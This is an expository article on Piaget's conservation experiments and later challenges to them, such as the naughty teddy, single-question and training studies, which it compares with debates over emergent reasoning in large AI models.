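# Children's conservation experiments and the debate over emergent reasoning in AI

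## What conservation tasks test, and three explanations of children's errors

Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its arrangement or shape changes. Eight coins are still eight coins after someone pushes them apart, and pouring a drink into a taller glass does not make more of it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that children under about six or seven usually think the quantity has changed, and he treated this as evidence about how thinking develops in general. He published the main experiments in 1941, in a book on number with Alina Szeminska and a book on physical quantities with Bärbel Inhelder, which the Université de Genève describes as the main work on how conservation arises.

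Psychologists have since repeated the experiments many times and got the same answers from children. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) reject much of Piaget's theory in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, but they write that no one seriously questions the reliability of these observations. Psychologists disagree about why young children answer as they do. The children might lack an idea that older children have, be partway through learning it, or already have it but be misled by something in the test. Researchers who study large AI models face a similar choice of explanations when one model fails a reasoning problem that a bigger model solves, and some of them have given the models conservation tasks.

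### How the tasks work

In the number task, as Cara (1990) describes it in *Modeling the child's development of cardinality*, the experimenter sets out a row of bottles and asks the child to make a matching row of glasses from a tray, taking just enough for one per bottle. The child confirms that there are as many glasses as bottles. The experimenter then lengthens one row, bunches it up, or bends it into a circle, and asks again whether there are more bottles, more glasses, or the same number of each. Whatever the child answers, the experimenter asks for a reason and then argues the other side. For example, if the child says the rows are still equal, the experimenter points out that one is much longer. Psychologists call children who pass this standard task conservers and those who fail it nonconservers. Nonconservers typically say that the longer row has more, even though they have just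 agreed that the two rows matched.

In the best-known version of the liquid task, a child agrees that two identical glasses hold the same amount, watches the experimenter pour one into a thinner or wider glass, and says whether the amounts are still equal. Piaget's own sessions were longer and less uniform. His *Child's Conception of Number* (1997), an English reissue of the 1941 book, includes a long exchange with Clairette, a four-year-old who has a glass of orangeade while her friend Odette has an equal glass of lemonade. When the experimenter pours Clairette's drink into two smaller glasses, she says that Odette has more and points to the lower levels in her own. When it is poured into a long thin tube, she says that she has more. After the experimenter pours it back, she firmly agrees that the drinks are the same, but at the next pouring she says they are not. A little later she says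 that Odette has more, for a new reason: "Because she has three glasses." Another child, aged five, goes by the number of glasses from the start. Piaget noted that the reasons differed between children and also within one child from moment to moment, so "children judge by height" oversimplifies what he saw.

Piaget and Inhelder (1966), in *La psychologie de l'enfant*, their short synthesis of this work, described the same plan for other quantities. With clay, the experimenter changes the shape of a ball and asks about the amount of clay, then its weight, then its volume, which the child judges from the water the clay displaces. With length, the experimenter slides one of two equal rods ahead of the other, or shows two equal straight lines and then breaks one into segments set at angles.

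Children's usual answers change with age in a fairly regular way. Between four and six, most children say that pouring changes the amount of liquid. UEFAP's *The Concept of Number*, a short account of Piaget's findings, places an unsettled period at about five and a half to six. A child in this period may accept that the amount stays the same when the liquid is poured into two glasses but insist that it is greater when the liquid is poured into three. Between six and a half and eight, children give the right answer at once. They conserve number at about six or seven, the amount of clay at seven or eight, its weight at nine or ten and its volume at eleven or twelve. Piaget and Inhelder warned that all their ages were rough averages.

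### Piaget's explanation: reversible operations

Piaget took these answers as signs of two kinds of thinking. In his scheme, a child is preoperational from about two to seven, and reasons with concrete operations from seven or eight until eleven or twelve. An operation is an action that a person can both carry out and undo in the head. Adding is an operation because subtracting reverses it (Piaget, 1976, *Piaget's Theory*). "Concrete" means that the child can operate on things but not yet on hypotheses expressed in words.

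On this account, preoperational children compare states and neglect the change that connects them. They judge that there is more water because it stands higher. They know that somebody poured it, but they do not think of the pouring as a change of shape that could be reversed. Clairette, for example, accepted that the drinks were equal again once she saw the orangeade back in its old glasses, but this did not improve her judgment of the next pouring.

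Children of seven or eight justify the right answer in several ways, which Piaget and Inhelder sorted by their logic. Some appeal to identity, saying that it is the same water and nobody added or removed any. Some appeal to inversion, saying that you could pour it back as it was before. Others appeal to compensation, saying that the column is higher but also thinner, so the amount is the same.

Piaget gave conservation so much weight because of an argument about reversibility. A change that a person can reverse in thought must leave something fixed, or there would be no way back, and what stays fixed is the conserved quantity. Piaget inferred that a child who sees that the amount of water stays the same after pouring has a complete system of reversible changes in place. That inference is doubtful, because the child might hold the right belief for a simpler reason, such as having noticed that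 pouring never seems to change the amount. This is a good part of why Piaget wanted justifications as well as answers.

In *Child's Conception of Number*, he also made the stronger claim that children do not first have an idea of quantity and then discover that it is constant. In his view, children who do not yet conserve use "more" to compare how things look, such as which is higher or wider. If he is right, young children have no notion of the amount they are being asked about. The same wrong answer would also fit a critic of the test's explanation, that the child does have a notion of amount but has taken "more" to mean "higher".

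Piaget described a more gradual change than the one often attributed to him. A caption in a Macmillan textbook describes children as unshakable in their belief that the taller column holds more and, a year or two later, as equally unshakable in their belief that the amounts are equal. It presents this as the usual illustration of discontinuous development. Piaget, however, wrote that children construct conservation gradually. Inhelder followed the same children over time, and she and Piaget called the process "very gradual", though children did not return to a level they had left. *Piaget's Theory* requires stages to follow a constant order and each stage to allow for step-by-step construction, but it does not require the change to be fast.

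Piaget also did not expect children to grasp all forms of conservation at once. Besides the clay results, he reported a parallel order for sugar dissolving in water. Before seven or eight, children suppose that the sugar has ceased to exist. Then they accept that it remains as invisible grains, but think the grains have no weight. At nine or ten they think the grains have weight, and at eleven or twelve they think the grains also take up room, so they expect the water to stay at the level it reached when the lump went in. Piaget called this staggered development *décalage*, a time lag. Gelman and Baillargeon point out that he never really claimed that every concrete-operational ability rests on one structure, or that all of them emerge in step. This is a fair defence, but a theory that permits any delay between amount and weight is compatible with almost any pattern of ages. It still needs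 to explain why a child who reasons correctly about the amount of clay in a ball needs two more years to apply the same reasoning to its weight.

### Stage shift, gradual learning and task artifact

A stage shift is a change to a new kind of reasoning that is sudden, general across tasks, or both. Piaget was committed to the change being general, and much less to it being sudden. People who argue about "stages" often have different parts of this definition in mind.

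Gradual learning is improvement without any single moment of change. The child has several strategies at once, such as judging by height, counting the glasses, or asking whether anyone added anything, and over months uses the better ones more often. On this view, seven is just the approximate age at which children use the better strategies often enough to pass Piaget's test.

A task artifact is a result caused by features of the test, such as its wording or scoring, rather than by the ability the test is meant to measure. Lecture slides from Université de Bourgogne, *Psychologie du Développement* (2023), include two possible sources of artifacts among the standard criticisms of Piaget. The tasks depend heavily on language, and they require the child to hold back a tempting wrong answer. The slides add that children show some ability with number very early.

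The artifact explanation relies on a distinction between competence, what a child is able to do, and performance, what the child does on a given test. A test can produce a false negative, missing an ability the child has, or a false positive, crediting the child with an ability they lack. Piaget counted a child as a conserver only if the child both said "the same" and gave an adequate reason. The psychologist Charles Brainerd objected, in work that Cara reviews, that this rule produces false negatives because a child can understand conservation without being able to explain it. Dropping the demand for reasons makes false positives more likely, because a child who has merely fallen into saying "the same" will pass. Brainerd thought that careful procedure could prevent these false positives. One such safeguard is a control item, a question on which the shortcut answer is wrong. For example,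 the experimenter adds a glass to the row, so a child who always says "the same" fails.

If children pass a gentler version of the task a year before they pass Piaget's, the gentler version may have revealed a competence that the standard one hid, or it may be so easy that children pass it without the concept. Cara concluded that no single test can separate children who have a concept from children who do not, and that researchers should look at the pattern of success across a set of related tasks. He also called the question of whether a child has the concept of number nearly meaningless, since a child always understands something about number and it is more useful to find out what. That seems right about number, but it leaves open whether the child's understanding changes in kind, and the three explanations lead to different expectations about that.

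| | Stage shift | Gradual learning | Task artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success well before age six | Rare, and a reason to suspect that the test was too easy | Patchy: some children, on small or familiar problems | Common once the misleading feature is gone |
| Response to brief training | Small and narrow, except in children already close to the change | Steady gains that fade as problems grow less like the trained ones | Fast and broad, because the child only has to learn what the question means |
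| Change in one child | One-way, through a short unsettled period | Old and new strategies side by side, with frequent slips back | Sudden or not, depending on when the child sees through the test |
| Agreement across tasks | Related tasks passed together, or at least in a fixed order | Loose, following what each child has had practice with | Tasks with the same trap failed together, whatever concept they involve |

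Much of the dispute is about training. Piaget and Inhelder reported that short-term learning is not enough to create operational structures. Free Psychotherapy Books' *learning development and education*, a textbook account of Piaget, says that a child may learn that weight stays constant in one case without understanding why or applying the rule to other objects. Researchers therefore need to test whether the learning transfers. Near transfer is success on new items of the trained kind, and far transfer is success on kinds of problem that were not part of the training. If a nonconserver learns about rows of chips in an afternoon and then also conserves liquid, that is hard to explain on Piaget's account. He could reply that the child was about to make the change anyway, which is reasonable for some children but unconvincing if he says it of every child who learns.

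Wavering between conserving and nonconserving answers does little to distinguish Piaget's account from gradual learning, because both predict it. Piaget described a transitional period in which, as Cara reports, a conserving answer may come right before a nonconserving one. The accounts differ on how long the mixture lasts and whether children who have started to conserve go back. Testing this requires observing individual children closely, because averages by age can hide sudden changes. If a hundred children each changed overnight, but on different nights, their average would still rise smoothly.

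Gelman and Baillargeon thought that the evidence available by 1983 had already gone against any "major qualitative shift" between preoperational and concrete-operational thought, partly because children's scores on related tasks agreed so poorly. They argued for describing each domain, such as number or classification, separately, without claiming that children know everything from the start. Their position allows for a good deal of gradual learning and for some errors that are artifacts of the tasks. Each of the three explanations can be true of different children or different tasks, and experiments in this field more often change how much weight each one deserves than rule one out.

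### Why the same explanations arise for AI models

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts, and a large AI model is a neural network with billions of these weights or more. Scaling means increasing a model's size, its training data or the computation used to train it. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and people often add that it appears suddenly.

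A model's test score, like a child's answer, is a performance from which competence has to be inferred. If a small model fails a reasoning test and a larger one passes, the larger model may process the problem in a new and more abstract way, which corresponds to a stage shift. Or each increase in scale may have brought some improvement, and the larger model was the first to reach the pass mark. Or the result may be an artifact, because strict scoring can hide partial progress and awkward wording can make a capable model fail. This last possibility is central to the dispute over sudden gains.

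One flaw in the comparison affects the table above. A seven-year-old is the same individual who failed at five, whereas a small and a large model are usually separate systems with separate training, so the closest counterpart to watching one child change is watching one model during its training. Models are also at risk of false positives that few four-year-olds would produce, because many textbooks and web pages describe Piaget's two glasses. A model trained on those pages can give the correct answer, and justify it by height and width, from the text alone. Asking for reasons, which Piaget did to guard against lucky answers, is therefore a much weaker check on a language model than on a child. Control items, in which the quantity does change, remain useful if the change is one that the familiar story does not include.

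## The naughty teddy experiment and other changes to the task

If a feature of Piaget's test causes children's errors, children should pass at a younger age when experimenters remove it. From the late 1960s, psychologists tested this by changing who moved the counters, how often the adult asked the question, which words the adult used, or whether the child saw the change happen. Children usually did better, but psychologists disagree about how much these successes prove.

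### An accident in place of an experimenter

James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson published the best-known of these experiments in *Conservation Accidents* (1974). They suspected that children misunderstood what the adult was asking. The experimenter says "now watch", stretches out a row of counters, and then asks about the two rows. In their words, the experimenter "refers behaviourally to length although he continues to talk about number". Because people usually talk about what they have just done, a child may take the question to be about length.

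The experiment included 80 children aged between four years two months and six years three months. In the intentional condition, which followed Piaget, the experimenter set out two rows of four counters and asked whether there was more in one row, more in the other, or the same in both. The experimenter then lengthened one row and asked again. In the accidental condition, the experimenter first showed the child a teddy bear in a box and said it was very naughty and might escape and spoil the game. After the child's first answer, the experimenter acted surprised, brought out the teddy, moved it over one of the rows so that the counters went out of line, and repeated the question. The children did the task with equal and unequal numbers of counters, and with equal and unequal lengths.

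Cara reports that 54 of the 80 children answered correctly about the equal rows after the teddy's interference, and 33 after the experimenter's. Over all four tasks, the figures were about 72% and 34%. Textbooks usually quote 62% and 16%, as Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation* does. Those percentages, which correspond to 50 and 13 children, must come from a stricter count across the tasks together, because 33 children were right about the equal rows alone even after the experimenter's interference.

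The order of the two conditions also mattered. Among children who began with the teddy, 80% passed with it, and 47.5% then passed the standard version. Among those who began with the standard version, 35% passed it, and 55% then passed with the teddy. The cleanest comparison uses only each child's first condition, which gives 80% against 35%, a wider gap than the one usually reported for equal rows. Starting with the standard version also seems to have made some children less likely to answer correctly with the teddy, as though they had already decided what the adult was asking about.

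JoVE, which publishes videos of laboratory methods, includes a small modern version of the naughty teddy experiment with 20 children aged four to six. Each child took part in only one condition. Children gave the right answer 62% of the time when the bear made the change and 12% of the time when the experimenter did.

Other repetitions gave weaker results. Light, Buckingham and Robbins (1979) followed the original procedure with 60 children on the length tasks. About 30% of judgments were correct in the accidental condition and 17.5% in the standard one, and two-thirds of the children failed both. According to Cara, several other groups confirmed the difference, but Moore and Frye (1986) found no reliable difference with rows of seven counters, whereas McGarrigle and Donaldson had used four. Two other groups did find it with seven. Eames, Shorrocks and Tomlinson (1990) failed to reproduce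 the effect.

Light and his colleagues thought the teddy was an unconvincing accident, since children know the experimenter is controlling it, so they designed a more believable one. Two children raced to place pasta shells on a grid, each starting with the same amount in matching containers. The experimenter pretended to notice that one container had a sharp chipped edge, poured its shells into a wider one, and asked whether the children still had the same amount. The question now had an obvious purpose, because the race was fair only if the amounts were equal. In this version 70% of the children conserved, compared with 5% in the traditional one. Bovet and colleagues (1981) used the same idea and found that about 81% conserved, compared with 25% on the standard task. No child passed the standard task but failed the modified one.

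Almost no children pass only the standard version, and this matters more than the size of the gap. If the two versions differed only in how much they confused children at random, some would. The accidental version is consistently easier, but many children fail it too, so it does not reveal an ability that every four-year-old already has.

### Asking only once

A second suspicion was that repeating the question misled children. The experimenter asks whether the amounts are equal, the child correctly says yes, and a moment later the experimenter asks again. Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012), in *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, give the example of a parent who asks a child twice whether they have washed their hands. The child infers from the second question that the parent did not believe the first answer. Children who have learned this at home and at school may change a correct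 judgment because they think the adult wants a different answer.

Susan Rose and Marion Blank tested the idea in 1974 by leaving out the first question. Six-year-olds who judged the rows only after the change made fewer errors than those who judged them before and after, and they still did better on the standard task a week later.

Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant ran a larger study in 1984, with 252 children in Devon aged from about five to eight. Each child did twelve problems, which used counters, Plasticine and liquid. A third of the children were asked the standard two questions, a third were asked one question after the change, and the rest saw only the final arrangement. Samuel and Bryant included the last group because a child who hears one question might just compare whatever is on the table, in which case watching the change would make no difference.

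Children did best with one question at every age. The five-year-olds averaged 7.3 errors out of twelve with one question, 8.5 with two, and 8.6 when they saw only the final arrangement. The eight-year-olds averaged 1.3, 1.7 and 3.3. So the second question does mislead some children, but removing it reduced the five-year-olds' errors by only about one in twelve, while the eight-year-olds made about seven fewer errors than the five-year-olds when both were asked two questions. Watching the change helped the eight-year-olds, but five-year-olds who watched it and were asked two questions made about as many errors as those who saw only the final arrangement.

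Researchers have not always found that one question is easier than two. Porpodas (1987), as summarised by ShortCutsTV (2017), concluded that the number of questions was not really the problem. He thought the talk interfered with children's ability to carry over information from before the change. Like Piaget's explanation, this places the difficulty in the child's thinking, but in a different part of it.

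Baucal and Stepanović (2006), in *Conservation or conversation*, devised a more direct test. They poured the liquid into a glass of the same shape, so it looked the same afterwards, and repeated the question. A child who changes their answer here cannot have been misled by the height of the liquid. If repeating the question makes children fail, every child who changes their answer on this task should also fail the standard one. The answers of 58 children, whose average age was seven years ten months, did not fit that pattern.

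In the 2012 study, Baucal and colleagues gave both tasks to 104 Serbian first-graders, whose average age was seven years eight months. More than half of them, 58, changed their answer after watching juice go from one glass into an identical one, so adults' questions evidently do sway children. But 11 of those 58 passed the standard task, in which the juice went into a tall thin glass, and 28 of the 46 who kept to their answer with identical glasses failed it. The second question alone does not explain those 28 failures, since the same children had not changed their answer when asked it about identical glasses.

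The recorded conversations show how children persuade themselves that the amounts differ. After the experimenter had poured juice between two identical glasses, two children who had both passed the standard task agreed that one glass held more. One of them explained that the experimenter had poured in a little extra. Another child looked closely, saw that the levels differed by a line, and said the amounts were unequal. She may well have been right that the levels differed, since nobody pours perfectly.

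Repeating a question also does not affect every answer equally. *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006) reports on 136 children aged five, seven and nine who watched a live presentation and a week later answered twenty questions, each asked three times in one interview. They were more likely to change an answer when they had no means of answering the question. If this holds for conservation, the children who change their answer when asked again are mostly those who were unsure about the amount to begin with. That would not be enough to support the artifact explanation, which supposes that they knew the amount was the same.

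*Conservation without conversation* (1980) describes a wordless version of the task. Experimenters taught young children nonverbal signals for comparing two quantities, then poured one of two equal quantities into a jar of a different shape and asked, without speaking, for a comparison. Children who had failed the spoken version were more likely to conserve in the wordless one.

### "Army" and "soldiers"

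In a study published in 1979, Ellen Markman changed one word of the task. Four- and five-year-olds saw two equal rows of toys, and the experimenter lengthened one row in the usual way. Some children heard the rows called "my soldiers" and "your soldiers", and others heard "my army" and "your army". The children who heard "army" conserved much more often, although the toys, the lengthening and the repeated question were the same for both groups.

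Markman's explanation is that a number such as eight describes a group of soldiers, not any one soldier. A plural noun such as "soldiers" directs the child to the individuals, while a collection noun such as "army", "forest" or "family" directs the child to the whole. If she is right, the children who failed with "soldiers" understood that number stays the same but were not thinking of the group as something with a number. However, the result has not replicated well for conservation. Hodges and French (1988) found that collection words helped children with class inclusion (the question of whether there are more roses or more flowers in a bunch) but did not help them conserve number.

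### Magic mice and two-year-olds

Three years after her 1969 training study, Rochel Gelman published a game in which the adult changed the objects out of the child's sight. Children aged about three to six saw two plates of toy mice, for example three on one and two on the other. The experimenter called the plate with three "the winner" without mentioning number, covered both plates, shuffled them, and asked the child to find the winner. After several rounds, the experimenter secretly altered the winning plate. Some children lifted the cover to find the three mice closer together or farther apart, and others found one mouse missing.

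Children shown a new spacing mostly still treated the plate as the winner. When a mouse was missing, children were surprised, searched for it, and could often say that putting one back would fix the problem. The design's great strength is that one kind of change matters and the other does not, so a child who ignores both fails. The experiment shows that preschoolers separate number from spacing when there are two or three items. It does not show that they would still judge two rows equal after watching an adult stretch one, because they never see anyone move anything and only compare a plate with their memory of "three". Critics of Gelman have argued along these lines that she removed the disturbance a child must overcome to conserve number. Her own explanation of failures on the standard task, as Cara summarises it, was that children who count poorly lack confidence in their judgments. This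 fits well with the evidence that repeated questions mostly shift uncertain answers.

Jacques Mehler and Thomas Bever had made a bolder claim in 1967. They showed children two equal rows of four, then added two to one row and squeezed it until it was shorter than the other. Asked which row had more, children between two and a half and about three years two months chose the short row of six. Children between that age and four and a half chose the longer row of four, while older children, like the youngest, chose the row of six. Mehler and Bever concluded that the logical capacity is present very early and that young children then temporarily fail to use it. According to Cara, they claimed that only immature memory and attention stop two-year-olds from showing conservation on the standard task.

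Piaget replied in 1968 that this was not a conservation experiment, because Mehler and Bever had added two objects. The youngest children could also have picked the right row for a poor reason, such as that it looked more crowded. Piaget had the stronger argument, because a child can choose the larger of two rows by perception, without any view about what rearrangement does to number. Harry Beilin repeated the experiment the same year and did not find the early success that Mehler and Bever had reported.

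### How a child can pass without understanding

A version of the objection to Mehler and Bever also applies to the naughty teddy experiment. A conservation task is hard because the child has to judge that the number is the same even though the row looks longer. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* describes the pull of the longer row as a length-equals-number rule of thumb and examines whether even adults have to suppress it. If the teddy's escape is exciting enough, a child may pay no attention to what happened to the row and so repeat "the same" when asked again. The experimenter then scores a pass for a child who never faced the conflict between length and number.

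Suppose a five-year-old called Anna answers "the same" to every question about amounts, perhaps because she has found that adults accept it. When an experimenter shows her two rows of five counters and stretches one, she says "the same" and is right. She would be right on a hundred such trials, so more of them cannot distinguish her from a child who understands that stretching a row doesn't change the number of counters. Researchers have also had to guard against this shortcut when testing AI models.

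An experimenter can place a row of six beside a row of five, then spread out the five until their row is longer. *The determinants of strategic thinking in preschool children* includes such rows, with the question "which line has more blocks?" before and after the change. Anna says "the same" and fails. This control misses a child who simply repeats the first answer, because that child will say that the six has more both times and pass. To catch that child, the experimenter must change the number in full view, for example by taking one counter from one of two equal rows of five and spreading the remaining four to the old length.

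| What the child does | Equal rows, one stretched | Six against five, the five stretched to be longer | Equal rows, one counter removed and the rest stretched to the old length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "the same" | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Picks the longer row | Fails | Fails | Fails, since the lengths match |
| Repeats the first answer | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Counts both rows afresh | Passes | Passes | Passes |
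| Reasons from what was done to the row | Passes | Passes | Passes |

McGarrigle and Donaldson did include unequal rows and unequal lengths, so children like Anna cannot account for their results. But a child who was watching the teddy and repeated the first answer could have passed everything. Moore and Frye tested for this by letting the teddy add or take away a counter. If the accident had only cleared up a misunderstanding, children should have noticed this real change at least as well as when the experimenter made it. They did not, and if anything they did worse. Light and Gilmour (1983) found something similar with the area inside a fixed length of fence, which looks as though it should stay the same when the fence is rearranged but does not. More children wrongly said that the area had stayed the same when the rearrangement seemed incidental to the story. So these settings make children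 readier to say that nothing has changed, whether or not it is true. This tendency explains part of the gap between 80% and 35%, though it does not cancel the early successes.

The fourth line of the table points to a different problem. A child who recounts the rows will be right every time, even without knowing that moving counters doesn't change their number. Recounting is easy with four counters, and Baker and Sullivan (1970) had already found, in *The Influence of Some Task Variables and of Socioeconomic Class*, that kindergarten children were more likely to conserve number with smaller sets and more interesting materials. Cara suspects that the accidental task encourages this kind of check. After a mishap it is natural to ask whether the rows still match, and the child can find out by counting the counters or lining them up. When the experimenter moves them deliberately, the child has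 to relate the rows before the move to the rows after it, which Cara thinks is harder. Testing with larger sets, or with liquid, would show which children need to count.

Cara also questions McGarrigle and Donaldson's suggestion that passing Piaget's tasks might reflect a child's growing independence from what adults do as much as a gain in logic. If so, a child who has learned to ignore the adult's hands when judging the amount of clay should also ignore them when judging its weight, and there should be no lag between the two. Dockrell, Campbell and Neilson (1980) offered what seems the most sensible solution, which is that children rely on an adult's behaviour when they are unsure what the words mean or what the answer is, and stop relying on it, one subject at a time, as they become sure. On that view, the adult's behaviour does cause some wrong answers, but only in children whose grasp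 of the quantity is still weak.

### Whether the child must explain

McGarrigle and Donaldson did not ask children to explain their answers. They thought doing so would draw the child into further exchanges with the experimenter, which could affect later answers. Piaget's followers regarded these explanations as the main evidence, and they got different results when they asked for them.

Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie (1983) tested 128 children aged between four and nearly seven. Counting only their judgments, 80% conserved in the accidental condition and 34% in the standard one. When the researchers also required a reason of one of Piaget's three kinds, the accidental figure fell to 25%, and the difference between the conditions disappeared. Parrat-Dayan and Bovet (1982) tested 39 children, of whom 23 conserved after an accident and 13 could justify it. Many justified it by putting the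 counters back opposite one another. Parrat-Dayan and Bovet held that this was not yet Piaget's reversibility, because a child who can put things back may still not see that doing so proves the number never changed.

Whether the rest of the 80% are false positives depends on what one thinks an explanation measures. If a child must be able to say why, more than half the children in the Neilson study passed the accidental task without understanding it. But the scene may have shaped the reasons they gave. After an accident, three-quarters of the justifications were about reversing the change. In the standard condition, 30% were about reversing it and 54% were that nothing had been added or taken away. When a bear has just made a mess, "put them back" is the obvious thing to say, and a child who says it need not have a shallower idea of number.

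Gary Y. Larsen pointed out in 1977 that the search for hidden competence has no natural end, because whenever children fail, a researcher can say that some other factor got in the way, and other factors are always present. Requiring children to give reasons for their answers ends the search, but it produces the false negatives that Brainerd objected to. Removing a counter in plain view serves the same purpose with fewer false negatives. It catches both Anna and the child who was only watching the bear, without asking either of them to explain anything.

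## Gelman's 1969 training study and what training can show

Researchers can also keep Piaget's tasks unchanged and try to teach children to pass them. In 1969, Rochel Gelman gave practice with number and length to five-year-olds who had failed to conserve number, length, liquid and clay. When she retested them on all four, they answered nearly all the number and length questions correctly, and about 60% of the questions about liquid and clay, which they had not practiced.

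Piaget thought that children construct conservation over years, but the children in Gelman's study conserved after 192 short trials. Either conservation is much easier to learn than he supposed, or these children already knew most of what they needed. Gelman later changed her interpretation of the results.

### How the training worked

Gelman borrowed her method from Harry Harlow's research on monkeys. Harlow had found that monkeys given many short problems of one kind get quicker at solving new ones, which he called forming a learning set. Gelman's children worked through 32 problem sets of six trials each. Half the sets were about number and used three rows of chips, and half were about length and used three sticks. On each trial the child had to pick two rows with the same number of chips or two sticks of the same length, or two that differed, and then heard whether the answer was right.

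The table shows a possible number set, with made-up lengths. Each time, the question is which two rows have the same number of chips.

| Trial | Row A (five chips) | Row B (five chips) | Row C (three chips) | Choice of a child who goes by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 cm | 8 cm | 4 cm | A and B, right |
| 2 | 8 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm | A and C, wrong |
| 3 | 4 cm | 8 cm | 8 cm | B and C, wrong |
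| 4 | 4 cm | 8 cm | 4 cm | A and C, wrong |
| 5 | 12 cm | 8 cm | 8 cm | B and C, wrong |
| 6 | Loose cluster | Loose cluster | Loose cluster | No lengths to go by |

On the first trial, length and number agree, so a child can get it right by using either. Between trials 1 and 5 the child watches the experimenter squeeze or spread one or two of the rows, which makes length misleading. On the sixth trial the misleading cue is gone, which let Gelman see whether the child could judge number when nothing interfered. A child who always went by length would get the first trial right and the next four wrong, and would have to guess on the last.

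Gelman also had two comparison groups. One group saw the same chips and sticks and answered the same questions, but nobody told the children whether they were right. The other got feedback, but on choosing toys that were the same or different. Both groups gained far less than the trained children, so neither watching the rearrangements repeatedly nor practicing the words "same" and "different" with an adult who corrected mistakes was enough to produce the larger gains.

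Gelman and Baillargeon recount that the trained children soon reached a steady level and could justify their answers in the later tests. The children still conserved two to three weeks afterwards. Their weaker results on quantities they had not practised fit gradual learning, but the speed of their gains better fits the artifact explanation.

### Attention, conflict and uncovering

Gelman first explained her result in terms of attention. A row of chips has a number, a length, a spacing and a colour, and a child asked about number may go by length because longer rows usually contain more. In the training, answers based on length were repeatedly wrong and answers based on number were repeatedly right, so the children learned which one to look at. This accounts well for the trained quantities but less well for liquid. Learning to go by number in a row of chips does not teach a child what to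 attend to in a glass of water. At most, the training could have taught the children a general distrust of how long or tall things look, which would help only if they already had some idea of amount to use instead.

Others read the study as a demonstration of Piaget's own theory of how children progress, an interpretation Harry Beilin suggested in a 1977 review. Piaget and his colleagues thought that children advance when two of their ideas contradict each other and they have to reconcile them. Gelman's middle trials set appearance against number, and the feedback probably made the contradiction hard to miss. Gelman and Baillargeon accept that this interpretation may be right, but point out that the child must then already have had an idea of quantity for appearance to conflict with.

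Both readings therefore credit the child with some prior understanding. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, argued that many training studies are better seen as "procedures for uncovering a capacity" than as ways of creating one. By then she no longer thought it obvious that her own 1969 study was a learning experiment, although reviewers usually classified it as one.

A child could also pass the training by using a simpler rule. In the example, A and B are the right answer on all six trials, because moving chips never changes how many there are. A child who notices only that the first right answer stays right can ignore the chips from the second trial on. Harlow's monkeys learned much the same rule, to stay with whatever had just been rewarded. The rule would also let a child pass the later tests on all four quantities, since it amounts to repeating the first answer. The children's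 justifications make it unlikely that this rule fully explains their success.

### From brief training to prior ability

Gelman and Baillargeon present their argument as a reversal of Piaget's. Piaget held that children learn by fitting new information into structures they already have, so a child without the relevant structure cannot learn. It follows that a child who does learn must have had at least part of the structure. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about how many five-year-olds it applies to. But the argument depends on Piaget's view of learning, so it will not persuade someone who thinks a child can learn a new principle in an afternoon, as people learn the rules of a card game.

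Without Piaget's premise, the inference from "brief training worked" to "the ability was already there" needs four others:

1. The children improved because of the training.
2. Afterwards they really conserve, and have not just learned to give the expected answer.
3. The training was too short, or taught too little, to have created the ability.
4. What they had beforehand was the ability to conserve, and not just one ingredient of it.

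Gelman's comparison groups support the first premise in her own study, but it cannot be taken for granted elsewhere. Norton (1980), in *Task Orders and Stages of Development in Conservation Training*, gave 126 children in Victoria, British Columbia, conservation tests before training, straight after it and two weeks later. One group took all three tests without training. These children improved substantially between the second and third tests, and Norton thought that the second test itself had taught them, although nobody told them which answers were right. Without such a group, a researcher would attribute all of that gain to the training.

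Beilin's own training experiment, published in 1965, supports the same point. He showed kindergarten children three columns of corks and asked which of the outer two was like the middle one, with a buzzer and a token for a right answer. He then stretched or squeezed the middle column and asked again. This method was close to Gelman's but used far fewer trials, and children trained with it did not improve reliably more often than untrained children. Only one of his four methods did better than no training, and it had an adult explain the principle whenever a child made a mistake. No method helped with area, which he had not taught. If feedback merely clears up a misunderstanding about the question, about a dozen trials should have been enough.

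### Whether the trained children really conserve

Norton summarizes the Geneva group's three tests for whether a child has truly learned: the child reasons differently than before, the change extends to other tasks, and it lasts. Gelman's children did fairly well on all three. *Children's Understanding of Quantity* (Lister, 1971) describes a harsher test that the psychologist Jan Smedslund had added in 1961. Smedslund taught children to conserve weight by letting them predict what a piece of plasticine would weigh after he changed its shape and then check the prediction. Later he secretly took a bit away as he reshaped a piece, so that the weights no longer matched. The trained children gave up the idea that weight is conserved, while children who had come to it without training tended to keep it.

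The sensible reply to Smedslund's trick is that a piece must have gone missing, which is how preschoolers reacted in the mouse game when a mouse disappeared. Smedslund's trained children had learned only that the weights had come out equal every time so far, and one unequal weighing is a fair reason to drop a belief based on past weighings. Lister reports that trained children in studies of this kind often justified their answers by what they had seen happen, whereas children who conserved without training gave reasons why their answers had to be true. The trouble may therefore lie in teaching by weighing, and other kinds of lesson may hold up better.

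A lesson that Lise Wallach and Richard Sprott devised in 1964 held up better. They used equal numbers of dolls and beds, and first showed the child that each doll fitted in a bed. They then took the dolls out and spread out or bunched up one of the rows. If the child said there were no longer as many beds as dolls, they put the dolls back in the beds. They changed the number from problem to problem so the child could not memorise an answer. In 1970 Roll used their method and then tried Smedslund's way of undoing the learning, but the children still showed considerable transfer.

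Wallach and Sprott meant to teach reversibility, and Gelman and Baillargeon count the study as evidence that training can work without any conflict between ideas. That is doubtful, because a child who has just said there are too few beds, and then sees every doll in a bed, has met a contradiction as plain as any in Gelman's middle trials. Beilin's review is better evidence for Gelman and Baillargeon's view, since it found that some training designed to produce conflict worked and some did not.

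The reasons children give are the other evidence that they have not just picked up the expected answer. Botvin and Murray (1975) studied first-graders who had failed conservation tests of mass, weight, amount and number. Some joined groups of two nonconservers and three conservers who had to agree about mass and weight. Others only watched the experimenter question the children at the start, so they heard conflicting answers but did not join the discussion. Both groups improved dramatically, both on mass and weight and on quantities that nobody had discussed.

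Children might have copied the conservers because conservers are generally more persuasive, but Gelman cites work by Miller and Brownell that rules this out. The newly trained children's explanations are also evidence against simple copying, because they mostly differed from the ones the children had heard. The original conservers tended to say that the change could be undone, or that a gain in one dimension made up for a loss in another. The newly trained children mostly said that nothing had been added or taken away, or that the change made no difference.

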